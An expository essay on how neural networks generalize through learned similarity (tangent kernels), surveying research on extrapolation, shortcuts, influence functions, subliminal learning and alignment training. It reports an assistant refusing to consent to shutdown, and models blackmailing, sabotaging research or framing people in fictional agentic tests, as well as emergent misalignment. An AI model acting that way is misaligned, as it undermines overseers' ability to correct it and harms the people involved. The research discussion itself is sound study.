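This is a valid kernel with a single feature, p. Suppose the only training example is x₁, with the correct label p(x₁). Kernel regression then gives f(x) = p(x)p(x₁)p(x₁) = p(x), which is correct for every string, however many marks it has. The machine only compares each string with one example, but it extrapolates because its similarity depends on p, the property that determines the label.

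Writing down this kernel requires already knowing how to solve the task. It is harder to explain why training reaches a suitable kernel in one network and not in another. In the matching structure, each step receives only two bits. When 10 marks fall at random among 128 positions, an average of about 0.35 neighbouring pairs per string have both positions marked, so the 10,000 training strings contain each of the four possible pairs thousands of times. A string with 20 marks is new, but it gives no single step a new input. This is probably why the network extrapolated. The graph networks of Xu and colleagues similarly extrapolated when the designer had built in the right operation. Extra layers let a network respond to larger patterns of marks, some of which are common in strings with many marks but rare in the training data.

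The choice of optimizer can also affect accuracy on unseen inputs. In a smaller task, a fully connected network had to decide whether the centre of a 64-position string lay between two marks. After training on 1,024 examples, it was right on all 2,016 possible inputs, about half of which it had already seen. With more than two marks, networks trained by plain gradient descent lost accuracy outside the training set, and switching to Adam fixed this. The path-kernel formula, as extended by Guo and colleagues, covers both gradient descent and Adam.

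Most of the networks that Courtois and colleagues trained on the odd-even task did not learn the rule, even with an architecture that could express it.

### Unseen digits and letters

To look at the learned similarity directly, Guo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and plotted its gradient features in two dimensions using UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together. After 200 epochs, the five trained digits formed separate clusters. The digits 5 to 9 did not, not even the 7s, which look rather like 1s.

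Guo and colleagues' term for this, extrapolation failure, seems too harsh, because the training labels gave no signal for separating 7s from 9s and none of the five labels would be correct for a 7. The result does show that the learned similarity mainly reflects the distinctions in the training labels. A two-dimensional plot of features with thousands of dimensions can also hide clusters.

Printed digits are a fairer test because each has a correct answer. In a test on ten printed images of each digit, a network trained on handwritten digits classified 0s to 5s and 8s relatively well, but 6s, 7s and 9s poorly. Accuracy was higher where the printed digits were more similar to handwritten ones under the tangent kernel. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that networks mainly memorize and interpolate. But the network classified seven of the ten digits relatively well in a style it wasn't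 trained on, so the learned similarity evidently ignores some differences in style.

Guo and colleagues also tried the letters M, N, U, V and A. Their similarity to the digits stayed low throughout, without favouring any digit. Bell and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their three-cluster experiment, where kernel values rose with distance from the training data in most directions. The results may differ partly because Guo and colleagues divide by the lengths of the gradients, which removes the effect of gradients that grow with distance.

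### The rank gap

Guo and colleagues propose a way to detect inputs on which a network may fail. They calculate the rank of the training inputs' gradients, which is the number of independent directions among them, and then recalculate it with the test inputs' gradients added. If the rank rises, at least one test gradient has a component that no combination of training gradients can reproduce, and gradient descent has not moved the parameters along that component.

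In the six-unit ReLU network described earlier, the unit that no training input activated produced a gap between the two ranks that lasted throughout training. When all six thresholds lay within the range of the training inputs, the two ranks stayed equal.

A gap means that the training data leave part of the answer open, but it doesn't predict the answer. The photographs of faces are an example. For a linear predictor, the gradient is the input itself. The training photographs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have rank 1, and adding the test face, an unsmiling one marked HAPPY, (1, −1), raises the rank to 2. Training moves the weights only along (1, 1), so the output on the test face doesn't change. With the larger word, the training photographs are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the test face is (2, −1). The rank again rises from 1 to 2, but training now moves the output on the test face to 0.60 if the weights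 start at zero.

The test is also less informative for networks with far more parameters than training examples. The six-unit network has at most 18 parameters and was trained on 100 inputs. A network with far more parameters than examples usually has an invertible kernel table for any distinct inputs, in which case every new input raises the rank, even an ordinary one. For such networks, it would be more useful to measure what share of the new input's gradient lies outside the span of the training gradients.

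### Same or different, with new symbols

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, compare fixed and learned similarities on an abstract concept. A fully connected network receives two symbols, each a random list of d numbers, and judges whether they are the same. It trains on pairs made from L symbols and is tested on pairs of new symbols. A parameter γ sets the regime, from almost entirely lazy at 0.00001 to strongly feature-learning at 1.

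This result is consistent with the theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues that fully connected networks can't distinguish CC from CD, because the two settings encode symbols differently. In the theorem's setting, each letter has its own input entry in each position, so nothing learned about A and B applies to C. In Tong and Pehlevan's task, all symbols use the same d entries, so training on some symbols affects the weights that process the others.

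Four ReLU units are enough for a good solution. Let s and s′ be the sums of the entries of the two symbols. Then

f = |s + s′| − ρ|s − s′|

where ρ is a positive constant. If the symbols are the same, the last term vanishes and f is positive. If they differ, f is negative with probability (2/π)arctan(ρ), which is 94% for ρ = 10 and 99.4% for ρ = 100. The formula contains nothing about particular symbols, so it works equally well on new ones.

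Networks that learned features developed weights of this kind. Units that pushed the output towards "same" had parallel weights for the two symbols, units that pushed it towards "different" had opposite weights, and the latter had the stronger effect on the output. Tong and Pehlevan prove that such weights are optimal in a simplified network with squared units and fixed output weights. A heuristic calculation for ReLU networks then predicts the accuracy on new symbols:

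| Training symbols L | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | above 99.9% |

The prediction does not depend on d, and simulations matched it closely.

For the lazy regime, Tong and Pehlevan prove that the error is at most of order exp(−L/d²), so doubling the length of the symbols may require up to four times as many of them. The bound doesn't prove that lazy networks need this many. In simulations, though, they needed far more symbols than feature-learning networks, and the number increased with d. Lazy networks can succeed because pairs of equal symbols have different statistics from pairs of unequal ones. For instance, the sum of all the entries has twice the variance when the two symbols are the same.

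The advantage carried over to images. Feature-learning networks needed fewer training patterns to judge whether two blocks of black and white squares matched, or whether two shapes made of five squares were the same up to rotation. They also coped better with larger images. The advantage held only partly on photographs from CIFAR-100, where networks judged whether two pictures showed the same kind of object and were tested on kinds absent from training. More feature learning generally helped, but the network with the most did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that it overfitted the limited number of training classes.

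### Rules and exemplars

Psychologists distinguish between extending a category by a rule that uses as few features as possible and extending it by overall similarity to remembered examples, called exemplars. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapts experiments on people to test which of the two a machine does. The categories are "dax" and "fep", colour determines the label, and the test item is always a green circle.

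| Condition | Labelled "dax" | Labelled "fep" | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond | Purple circle | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond | Purple diamond | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond | Purple diamond, purple circle | Dax | Undecided |

Cue conflict has the same structure as the photographs of faces, and the learner's answer shows only which feature it prefers. Partial exposure distinguishes the two kinds of learner. The purple diamond shows that shape doesn't matter, since both shapes can be "fep". But it shares no features with the green circle, so it doesn't help a learner that goes by overlap with exemplars. Dasgupta and colleagues measure exemplar-based generalization by how much accuracy drops from zero shot to partial exposure.

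A kernel machine can be either an exemplar-based or a rule-based learner. Take the kernel from the OR example, in which items that share one feature have similarity s and items that share none have similarity 0. With labels of +1 for "dax" and −1 for "fep", the output on the green circle is s/(1 − s) in the zero-shot condition. Partial exposure has the same structure as the photographs with the odd face labelled "sad", so the output is again 2s²/(1 − 2s²). At s = 0.5 both outputs are 1, so partial exposure causes no drop and the machine generalizes by rule. At s = 0.2 the output falls from 0.25 to 0.09 with partial exposure, and a little noise could change the label to "fep".

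Dasgupta and colleagues tested several kinds of learner on points in the plane, with 300 points per class. Linear classifiers showed no drop in performance. Gaussian processes with a Gaussian kernel showed a large drop, which grew as the kernel narrowed. Neural networks fell in between, and larger networks were more exemplar-based. In tests on text and images, standard networks were exemplar-based and also biased toward some features over others.

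Their experiments also show that the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label is not enough to predict how a learner will extrapolate. Different mixtures of training examples with the same correlation, such as 0.58, can lead a learner to classify the missing combination quite differently.

### Predictions that settle on a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network's outputs often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data, rather than growing without limit as the theorems on linear extrapolation might suggest. The pattern appeared on eight datasets, including distorted photographs and drawings of familiar objects, with several loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers. The constant was often close to the best prediction that ignores the input. If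 70% of the faces in a training set are happy, that prediction is a 70% probability of "happy" under cross-entropy, or 0.4 under squared error with labels of +1 and −1.

*Exactness at Inference* (September 2026) restricts the claim that outputs grow without bound to regression networks without normalization layers, because those layers keep the activities of units within bounds. A classifier's probabilities can't grow without limit in any case. A sufficiently strange high-dimensional input may also activate the learned features so weakly that the output is little more than the network's final bias.

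In a network with a linear last layer, f(x) = W · P(x) + c, the output is close to c if an input activates almost none of the hidden units in P(x). Training with squared error sets c so that the average error is zero, which makes c equal to the average label minus the average of W · P(x) over the training set. The output for such an input is therefore close to the average label only if W · P(x) averages to roughly zero over the training set.

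In kernel terms, such an input is about equally similar to every training example, so the comparison no longer favours any label. Kang and colleagues use this effect to make decisions more cautious on unfamiliar inputs. *Exactness at Inference* warns that a moderate constant output may be more dangerous than one that grows wildly, because it looks plausible. Neither pattern predicts the answer for the unsmiling face marked HAPPY, because the word and the expression are both familiar and activate features that training has shaped.

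### Shortcut features

When two features are correlated in the training data, a network often relies on the one that is easier to learn. Researchers call that feature a shortcut if the correlation does not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) relates shortcuts to the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, which set how fast a network learns each pattern.

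Their theory covers linear networks and data that form clusters. Suppose that cluster k contains a fraction π of the examples, that its centre lies at distance m from the origin, at right angles to the other centres, and that all clusters have variance σ² in every direction. The eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is σ² + πm². With squared error, the trained predictor gives this direction a weight of size

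πm / (σ² + πm²)

Both quantities increase with π, so a feature shared by most of the examples is learned faster and ends up with more influence. The size of each effect depends on the spread of the clusters, as a calculation with fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 and m = 1 shows:

| Variance σ² | Larger cluster's speed relative to smaller | Larger cluster's final weight relative to smaller |
|---|---|---|
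| 0.01 | 8.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 5.2 times |

Tight clusters give the common feature a long head start but hardly any lasting advantage, while spread-out clusters give it a shorter head start but a larger lasting advantage. How quickly a network learns a shortcut is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it will eventually rely on it. The formula for the final weight describes the best linear predictor for the data, so it applies whether or not the kernel changes during training.

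Some researchers attribute shortcuts to cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the margin between the classes grows, even after the network has classified every example correctly. Lim and colleagues prove that a strong penalty on large outputs gives a linear network the same decision boundary as squared error. The formula above shows that squared error also favours common features, so increasing the margin can't be the only cause.

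For real networks, Lim and colleagues define the availability of a labelling g, a list of +1s and −1s, as

gᵀKg / (‖g‖²‖K‖)

where K is the kernel table and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Availability is high if the labelling lines up with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues. On the two training photographs from the first section, labelling by word and labelling by expression give the same list, (1, −1), so both have an availability of 0.55. If the two conflicting faces are added, the four-part kernel from that section gives 0.45 for the word and 0.20 for the expression. Nobody has to decide what the conflicting faces should be called, because the calculation uses only their similarities and the two candidate labellings. Unlabelled photographs can therefore reveal a preference that the labelled ones conceal.

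One experiment used Waterbirds, an image dataset in which 95% of the training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background and 95% of those of landbirds have land. A ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, correctly classified 93% of test waterbirds on water, but only 47% of those on land. It misclassified 24% of landbirds on water as waterbirds, but fewer than 1% of those on land.

The availability results for this collection are weaker evidence than they seem. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labelling after looking at the network's predictions. It differs from the correct labelling only in putting waterbirds on land into the landbird class, already the larger class. This brings it closer to a constant labelling, and constant patterns tend to have the largest eigenvalue whatever the pictures show. The difference in availability was also small, 0.015 with an uncertainty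 of 0.045 under cross-entropy. In a version with smaller birds and a network trained from scratch, labelling purely by background had a lower availability than the correct labelling, yet the network's predictions followed the background more closely.

The results on coloured digits are more convincing, because the two classes are about equal in size. The colour of the digits predicted the class for 95% of the training images, and labelling by colour had an availability 0.098 ± 0.013 higher than the correct labelling. In a similar test with a small patch in the corner of the image, the availability of the shortcut increased with the size of the patch.

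Earlier training can reverse a network's preference for a shortcut. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats in pictures where 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. A network trained from scratch relied on colour. One that had first trained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, relied more on the animal, and its kernel favoured the correct labelling over the shortcut throughout training. The last layer's weights started at zero, so the ImageNet network carried over only its features and the kernel built from them.

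## Measurements in large language models

Given a text, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Nobody can compute the full tangent kernel of such a model. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculates that the gradients for 1,000 texts would take up 40,000 gigabytes, even for a small model with 100 million parameters and only 100 of the possible next tokens. Researchers therefore measure pieces of the kernel, such as the similarity of one output to many training texts, or the effect of one training step on a few other prompts.

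### Tracing an output to training examples

One way to trace an output is to follow the loss on a test example z′ through training. Each step on a training example z lowers or raises that loss a little, and the influence of z is the sum of these changes. If every step uses a single example, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call this method TracIn and approximate each change by a dot product:

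fall in ℓ(z′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

For a network with one output, the right-hand side is ηℓ′(z)ℓ′(z′)K_t(x, x′), a term of the path-kernel formula multiplied by the slope of the test loss. Two examples that are very similar under the tangent kernel can therefore have almost no influence on each other if the network already gets one of them right.

The approximation is accurate for single steps. On handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.978. Replaying a long training run is impractical, so Garima and colleagues add up the dot products at a few saved checkpoints. This shortcut may make the estimates less accurate, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full calculation than the last checkpoint did, because gradients become small once the loss has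 flattened out.

To test the method, the team changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to plausible wrong ones and ranked each training image by its influence on the network's loss on that same image. A mislabelled image tends to rank high because few other images help the network fit its label. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the top fifth under each of two rival methods contained less than half.

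### The curvature correction

Influence functions, one of those rivals, address a different question: how would the trained model change if the training set contained one more copy of z? The classical formula for the change in an output f(x), per unit of extra weight on z, is

−∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where H is the Hessian of the training loss. This is a gradient dot product in which directions of high curvature count for less. Many training examples already pull on the parameters in those directions, so one more changes little.

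For a linearized network with squared loss, the correction has a simple meaning in terms of kernels. Take the sum of the losses, and add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. The dot product K(x, z) then becomes

[K(x, z) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(z)] / λ

which is the part of the similarity that the existing training examples do not account for, divided by λ. Suppose that x and z have the same gradient, of length 1. If the training set contains one other example with that gradient and λ is 0.1, the corrected similarity is 0.91. If it contains 100 of them, the corrected similarity is 0.01, although the plain dot product is still 1.

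Garima and colleagues object that influence functions can miss important data, because deleting one of 100 near-copies has almost no effect, even if the copies together had a large effect on the model. But TracIn does not account for how removing an example would have changed the other gradients, so it does not estimate what the model would have learned without that example. The two methods can rank the same training texts quite differently. Lin notes that the inverse Hessian in influence functions suppresses the directions that are strongest in the tangent kernel.

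### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced the Hessian with an approximation that never has negative curvature and treats each layer separately. This reduced the computation enough to apply the correction to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million.

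In their best-known example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses, saying it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts shared short strings of tokens with this exchange but had little to do with its meaning. Two of them, about Anglican bishops in colonial America and a coalition crisis in Israel, contained words such as "existing" and "continue". For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal does not want the crew to leave. The next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both texts have few words in common with the exchange but share its theme of wanting to go on.

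The larger model's similarity was therefore more abstract. Grosse and colleagues found the same trend in mathematics, programming and influence between languages. The most abstract patterns lay mainly in the middle layers, while those in the upper and lower layers were closer to the tokens. Influence was spread over many texts, so the models weren't simply reciting a few of them.

A training text had a strong influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero, even though the similarity seems obvious to a person. This is probably because the model learns to predict later tokens from earlier ones. A sentence that names a composer and then an opera trains it to produce the opera from the composer, which does not necessarily help it produce the composer from the opera.

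These results describe the similarity near the end of training. The formula assumes the parameters move only slightly, and the team expected it to miss events such as the formation of complicated new circuits. They also studied only pretrained models and left out the attention layers. They searched only a fraction of the training texts, so they may have missed some with more influence than those they found.

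Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, later found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. Most basically, they argue that a model's parameters can change without its behaviour changing. The shutdown example is good evidence that the larger model's gradients capture a shared theme, but it doesn't establish that removing the story about Hal would have changed the assistant's answer.

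### When fine-tuning follows a kernel

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples. The kernel description is more likely to hold here than in training from scratch, because the model may need to change only a little. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) examines why a model with over 100 million parameters can learn from a few dozen examples without overfitting. It extends the kernel theory to the optimizer Adam and tests it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved like training with a fixed kernel when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word.

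The criterion for lazy training, κ = CD/S², suggests why the prompt helps. To judge a film review, for example, the model can complete the sentence "The film was ___" with "great" or "terrible". Pretraining has already made the right word fairly likely, so the distance D to the correct outputs is small, which lowers κ. The kernel stays fixed during fine-tuning, but pretraining shaped it, so the result is as much evidence for a learned similarity as for a fixed one.

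For a language model, the tangent kernel of two prompts is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Ren and Sutherland worked out how one training step on prompt x with answer y changes the probabilities π on another prompt x′. In the form given by *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, the result is

change in log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

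G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores the model gives to the tokens at x. K carries the correction over to the scores at x′. A turns changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1.

In a simplified example, the vocabulary has three tokens and the model takes a training step towards "cat". K passes each token's correction only to the same token, with ηK equal to 0.1.

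| Token | Probability at x | Change in score at x′ | Probability at x′ before | Probability at x′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 20% | +0.08 | 10% | 11.2% |
| dog | 50% | −0.05 | 60% | 58.8% |
| fish | 30% | −0.03 | 30% | 30.0% |

The score for "fish" falls, but its probability stays the same because the score for "dog" falls further. In a real model, K also has entries that connect different tokens, so a training step towards one word can make an unrelated word more likely.

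*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and to reinforcement learning. These methods also push some answers down, which can raise the probability of the answer that was already the most likely, even though no label marked it as good. Suppose the probabilities are 1% for "cat", 69% for "dog" and 30% for "fish", and a step with ηK = 0.5 pushes "cat" down on the same prompt. "Cat" falls to 0.5%, "fish" falls to 26%, and "dog" rises to 73%.

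The formula is accurate for one small step, but it can predict a whole fine-tuning run only if K stays fairly stable. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed a weaker condition, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly the same during fine-tuning. Under that condition, similarities measured at the start indicate which prompts a training example will affect most, though not necessarily by how much.

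### Features in the tangent kernel

The kernel may also reveal which features a model uses. Lin computed the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel with the largest eigenvalues in trained networks and compared them with known features. An eigenvector ψ assigns a number ψ(xᵢ) to each text xᵢ in a sample, and the kernel extends it to a new text x through the sum Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ)K(xᵢ, x). Each eigenvector therefore acts as a possible concept that extends to texts outside the sample.

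The clearest test used modular addition with the numbers 0 to 28, a task for which researchers know how the trained network works. The network places each number on a circle, represents it by sines and cosines, and combines these into sines and cosines of the sum. The eigenvalues fell into two groups of 56 separated by sharp drops. Eigenvectors in the top group matched the waves for the individual numbers, scoring 27.5 out of 28, and those in the next group matched the waves for the sum, scoring 26.5. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

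Before training, the kernel already contained the waves for individual numbers, but not those for their sum. Its match with the waves for the sum rose during training, fastest around the time the network began to generalize. This agrees with the earlier calculation that the starting kernel of a fully connected network can't learn modular addition, and it shows which features the kernel lacked.

In Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model, the strongest eigenvectors on a set of children's stories matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the main directions of variation in the model's activations did. Lin presents this as support for a conjecture, because no theorem covers kernels that change during training. The match also doesn't show that the model uses those eigenvectors to choose words.

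### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers, and train a "student" copy of the model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat more often than it did before training.

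A short argument shows how this can happen. Let the teacher and the student start from the same parameters, and let the teacher move by a small amount Δ, which makes it love cats. Its output on a list of numbers x then shifts by about ∇f(x) · Δ. The student takes one step to imitate the shift, and moves in proportion to (∇f(x) · Δ)∇f(x). The dot product of this movement with Δ is

(∇f(x) · Δ)²

which is never negative, whatever x is. If Δ was a gradient step towards loving cats, imitating the teacher on any data moves the student in that direction or leaves the trait unchanged, to first order.

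The student can acquire the trait even when the numbers have little similarity to the question about animals. Suppose that the model has two parameters, that the gradient for the animal question is (0, 1), and that the teacher has moved by Δ = (0, 1). Two lists of numbers have gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), so their similarities to the question are 0.1 and −0.1. A linearized student that matches the teacher exactly on both lists must also move by (0, 1), so it acquires the whole trait. A student with a different starting point might have the two lists' gradients swapped. The same data would then move it by (0, −1) and give it the opposite trait, a dislike of cats. The argument therefore requires the teacher and student to share a starting point.

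The argument is limited because the dot product can be zero. A system prompt also doesn't change the teacher's parameters, so the argument applies to the set-up above only if the prompt changes the teacher's outputs roughly as a small parameter change would.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on details that are not part of the argument. They trained most students with LoRA, which leaves a layer's weights W₀ unchanged and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. The rank is the shorter dimension of these matrices. The table below gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves, for students based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The share was 8.9% before training.

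| LoRA rank | Qwen system prompt in training and test | ChatGPT system prompt in training and test | ChatGPT prompt in training, Qwen prompt in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 61.0% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 97.9% | 0.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 36.0% | 0.3% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 17.9% | 0.6% |

The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. In the animal experiments, training all the weights eliminated it, and testing with a different system prompt from the one used in training largely eliminated it. Applying the LoRA change only at the token "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

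The tangent kernel can explain the role of the prompt. For one layer, it is the sum of (a · a′)(g · g′) over pairs of token positions, one from each text, where a is the activity entering the layer at a position and g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output there. In a language model, the activities at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so a system prompt at the start produces the same activities whether it is followed by numbers or by a question about animals. The prompt's positions can therefore contribute strongly to the similarity of two otherwise unrelated texts.

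The kernel explains less about why the rank matters. LoRA normally starts with B at zero and A random, and its starting kernel replaces a · a′ with (Aa) · (Aa′). When the rank is high, a random A roughly preserves dot products, up to a common factor, so this kernel approaches that of full training as the rank grows. That is consistent with the effect fading at high ranks, but it doesn't explain why full training fails to transmit the trait or why cats transfer best at rank 8 and wolves at rank 32 or above.

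The word "artifact" in the paper's title may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models from OpenAI, which does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unknown whether LoRA causes the effect in those models.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far outside the task. One example is emergent misalignment, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned. Nief and colleagues mention it as a forerunner of subliminal learning. Researchers have called other surprising changes of this kind "weird generalization".

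To explain the spillover with a kernel account, someone would have to measure the gradient similarities between the narrow examples and the other questions before fine-tuning, and predict from them which questions will change. Without those measurements, the account could fit either result, by assuming a large similarity if the behaviour changed and a small one if it didn't. The single-step formulas have passed predictive tests of this kind, but that success doesn't automatically extend to thousands of steps, during which the kernel may change.

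A controlled experiment shows how much the spread of a trained preference to other topics depends on earlier training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of the same pretrained model on different documents about certain cheese preferences. One set of documents explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the copy trained on the affordability documents favoured cheaper items in art, fashion and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

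The labels fit two interpretations, as with the unsmiling face marked HAPPY, but here the researchers controlled what determined which one the model adopted. The documents had a stronger effect when the cheese conversations followed them than they had alone, so the conversations did more than preserve an existing preference.

The documents may have increased the model's similarity between cream cheese and cheap clothes, or they may only have given it a general preference for cheap things that the later training strengthened. Reversing the cheese preferences could help to distinguish the two. If the model had learned only the similarity from the documents, it should come to favour expensive things. An existing preference for cheap things would counteract this, as in the earlier example of transfer to an opposite rule.

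### Alignment training close to the test and far from it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested, on older models from Anthropic, whether the best way to prevent a kind of misbehaviour is to train on situations like it. This would be expected if similarity in the everyday sense determined how training generalizes. The tests are fictional scenarios in which the model acts as an agent and can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. One kind of training data showed an assistant behaving well in scenarios much like the tests. In another, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

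| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data. It also improved behaviour in a broader automated audit, whereas training on scenarios close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

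Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, look even less like the tests. In another experiment, these documents, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

A training scenario's resemblance to a test is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps. This counts against a kernel based on surface features, but not against the tangent kernel, under which giving advice about a dilemma and acting in one may be very similar. Kutasov and colleagues compared behaviour, not gradients, so their results can't show whether the two are similar in this sense. Researchers could use TracIn to compare the gradients from each training set with those from the audit transcripts.

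The quality of the answers also mattered. In the last step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Leaving out this step raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%, with the same user questions. In the simple kernel picture, rewriting the answers changes only the labels, but in a language model it also changes the inputs, because each word of an answer becomes part of the input for the next word.

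Some trained behaviour remained tied to narrow cues. The original Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, much as the students trained to prefer wolves lost that preference when the system prompt changed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

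Better results have come from work on failures that researchers can already measure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic cautions that such audits only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

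## Whether a learned similarity can settle what a concept covers

A network's tangent kernel can help predict how the network will label an unusual case, but that label may still be wrong. The similarity that the kernel measures could make the label correct only if it helped determine what the concept covers. Philosophers have argued about the same issue in people, asking whether the word "green" applies to a new thing because the thing is similar to others that people already call green.

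Nelson Goodman denied that similarity could explain what a concept covers. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he calls it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Any two things are alike in some way, so calling them similar tells us little until someone specifies which respects count and how much.

### Respects and weights

In one of Goodman's examples, a spectator at an airport may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about its owner and destination. Which bags are most alike depends on who compares them. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquids and a third holds a red one. The colourless liquids look more alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of dye. A thirsty person should therefore group the red liquid with the water.

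A kernel machine can generalize only if its kernel favours some properties over others. Goodman shows that we can't avoid choosing among properties by counting them all equally. If a property is simply a class of things, then in a universe of n things any two of them share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. With ten things, every pair shares 256. A kernel that counted all these properties equally would give each thing a similarity of 2ⁿ⁻¹ to itself and 2ⁿ⁻² to everything else. Kernel regression on m labelled examples would then give every new case the same output, the sum of the labels divided by m + 1. After training on one "happy" photograph labelled +1 and one "sad" photograph labelled −1, the output would be 0 for every other picture.

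Another of his objections, that likeness between pairs does not reveal what a whole group shares, does less damage to kernels. If one disc is red and blue, another is blue and yellow, and a third is yellow and red, each pair shares a colour but no colour is common to all three. In a second set, one disc is red and blue, another is red and yellow, and a third is red and green, so all three share red. A kernel that counts shared colours gives both sets the same similarity table. But a kernel also compares the discs with new cases, which can distinguish the two sets. If every disc is labelled 1, the output for a plain red disc is 0.5 after training on the first set and 0.75 after training on the second.

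Goodman argues that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" is superfluous. To say that two things are similar in both being red is just to say that both are red. Likewise, a kernel machine's sum of aᵢK(x, xᵢ) over the training examples equals w · Φ(x), a weighted sum of features with no explicit comparison to examples. The comparison is therefore one of two ways to write the same function, and both depend on a choice of features and weights.

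### Grue

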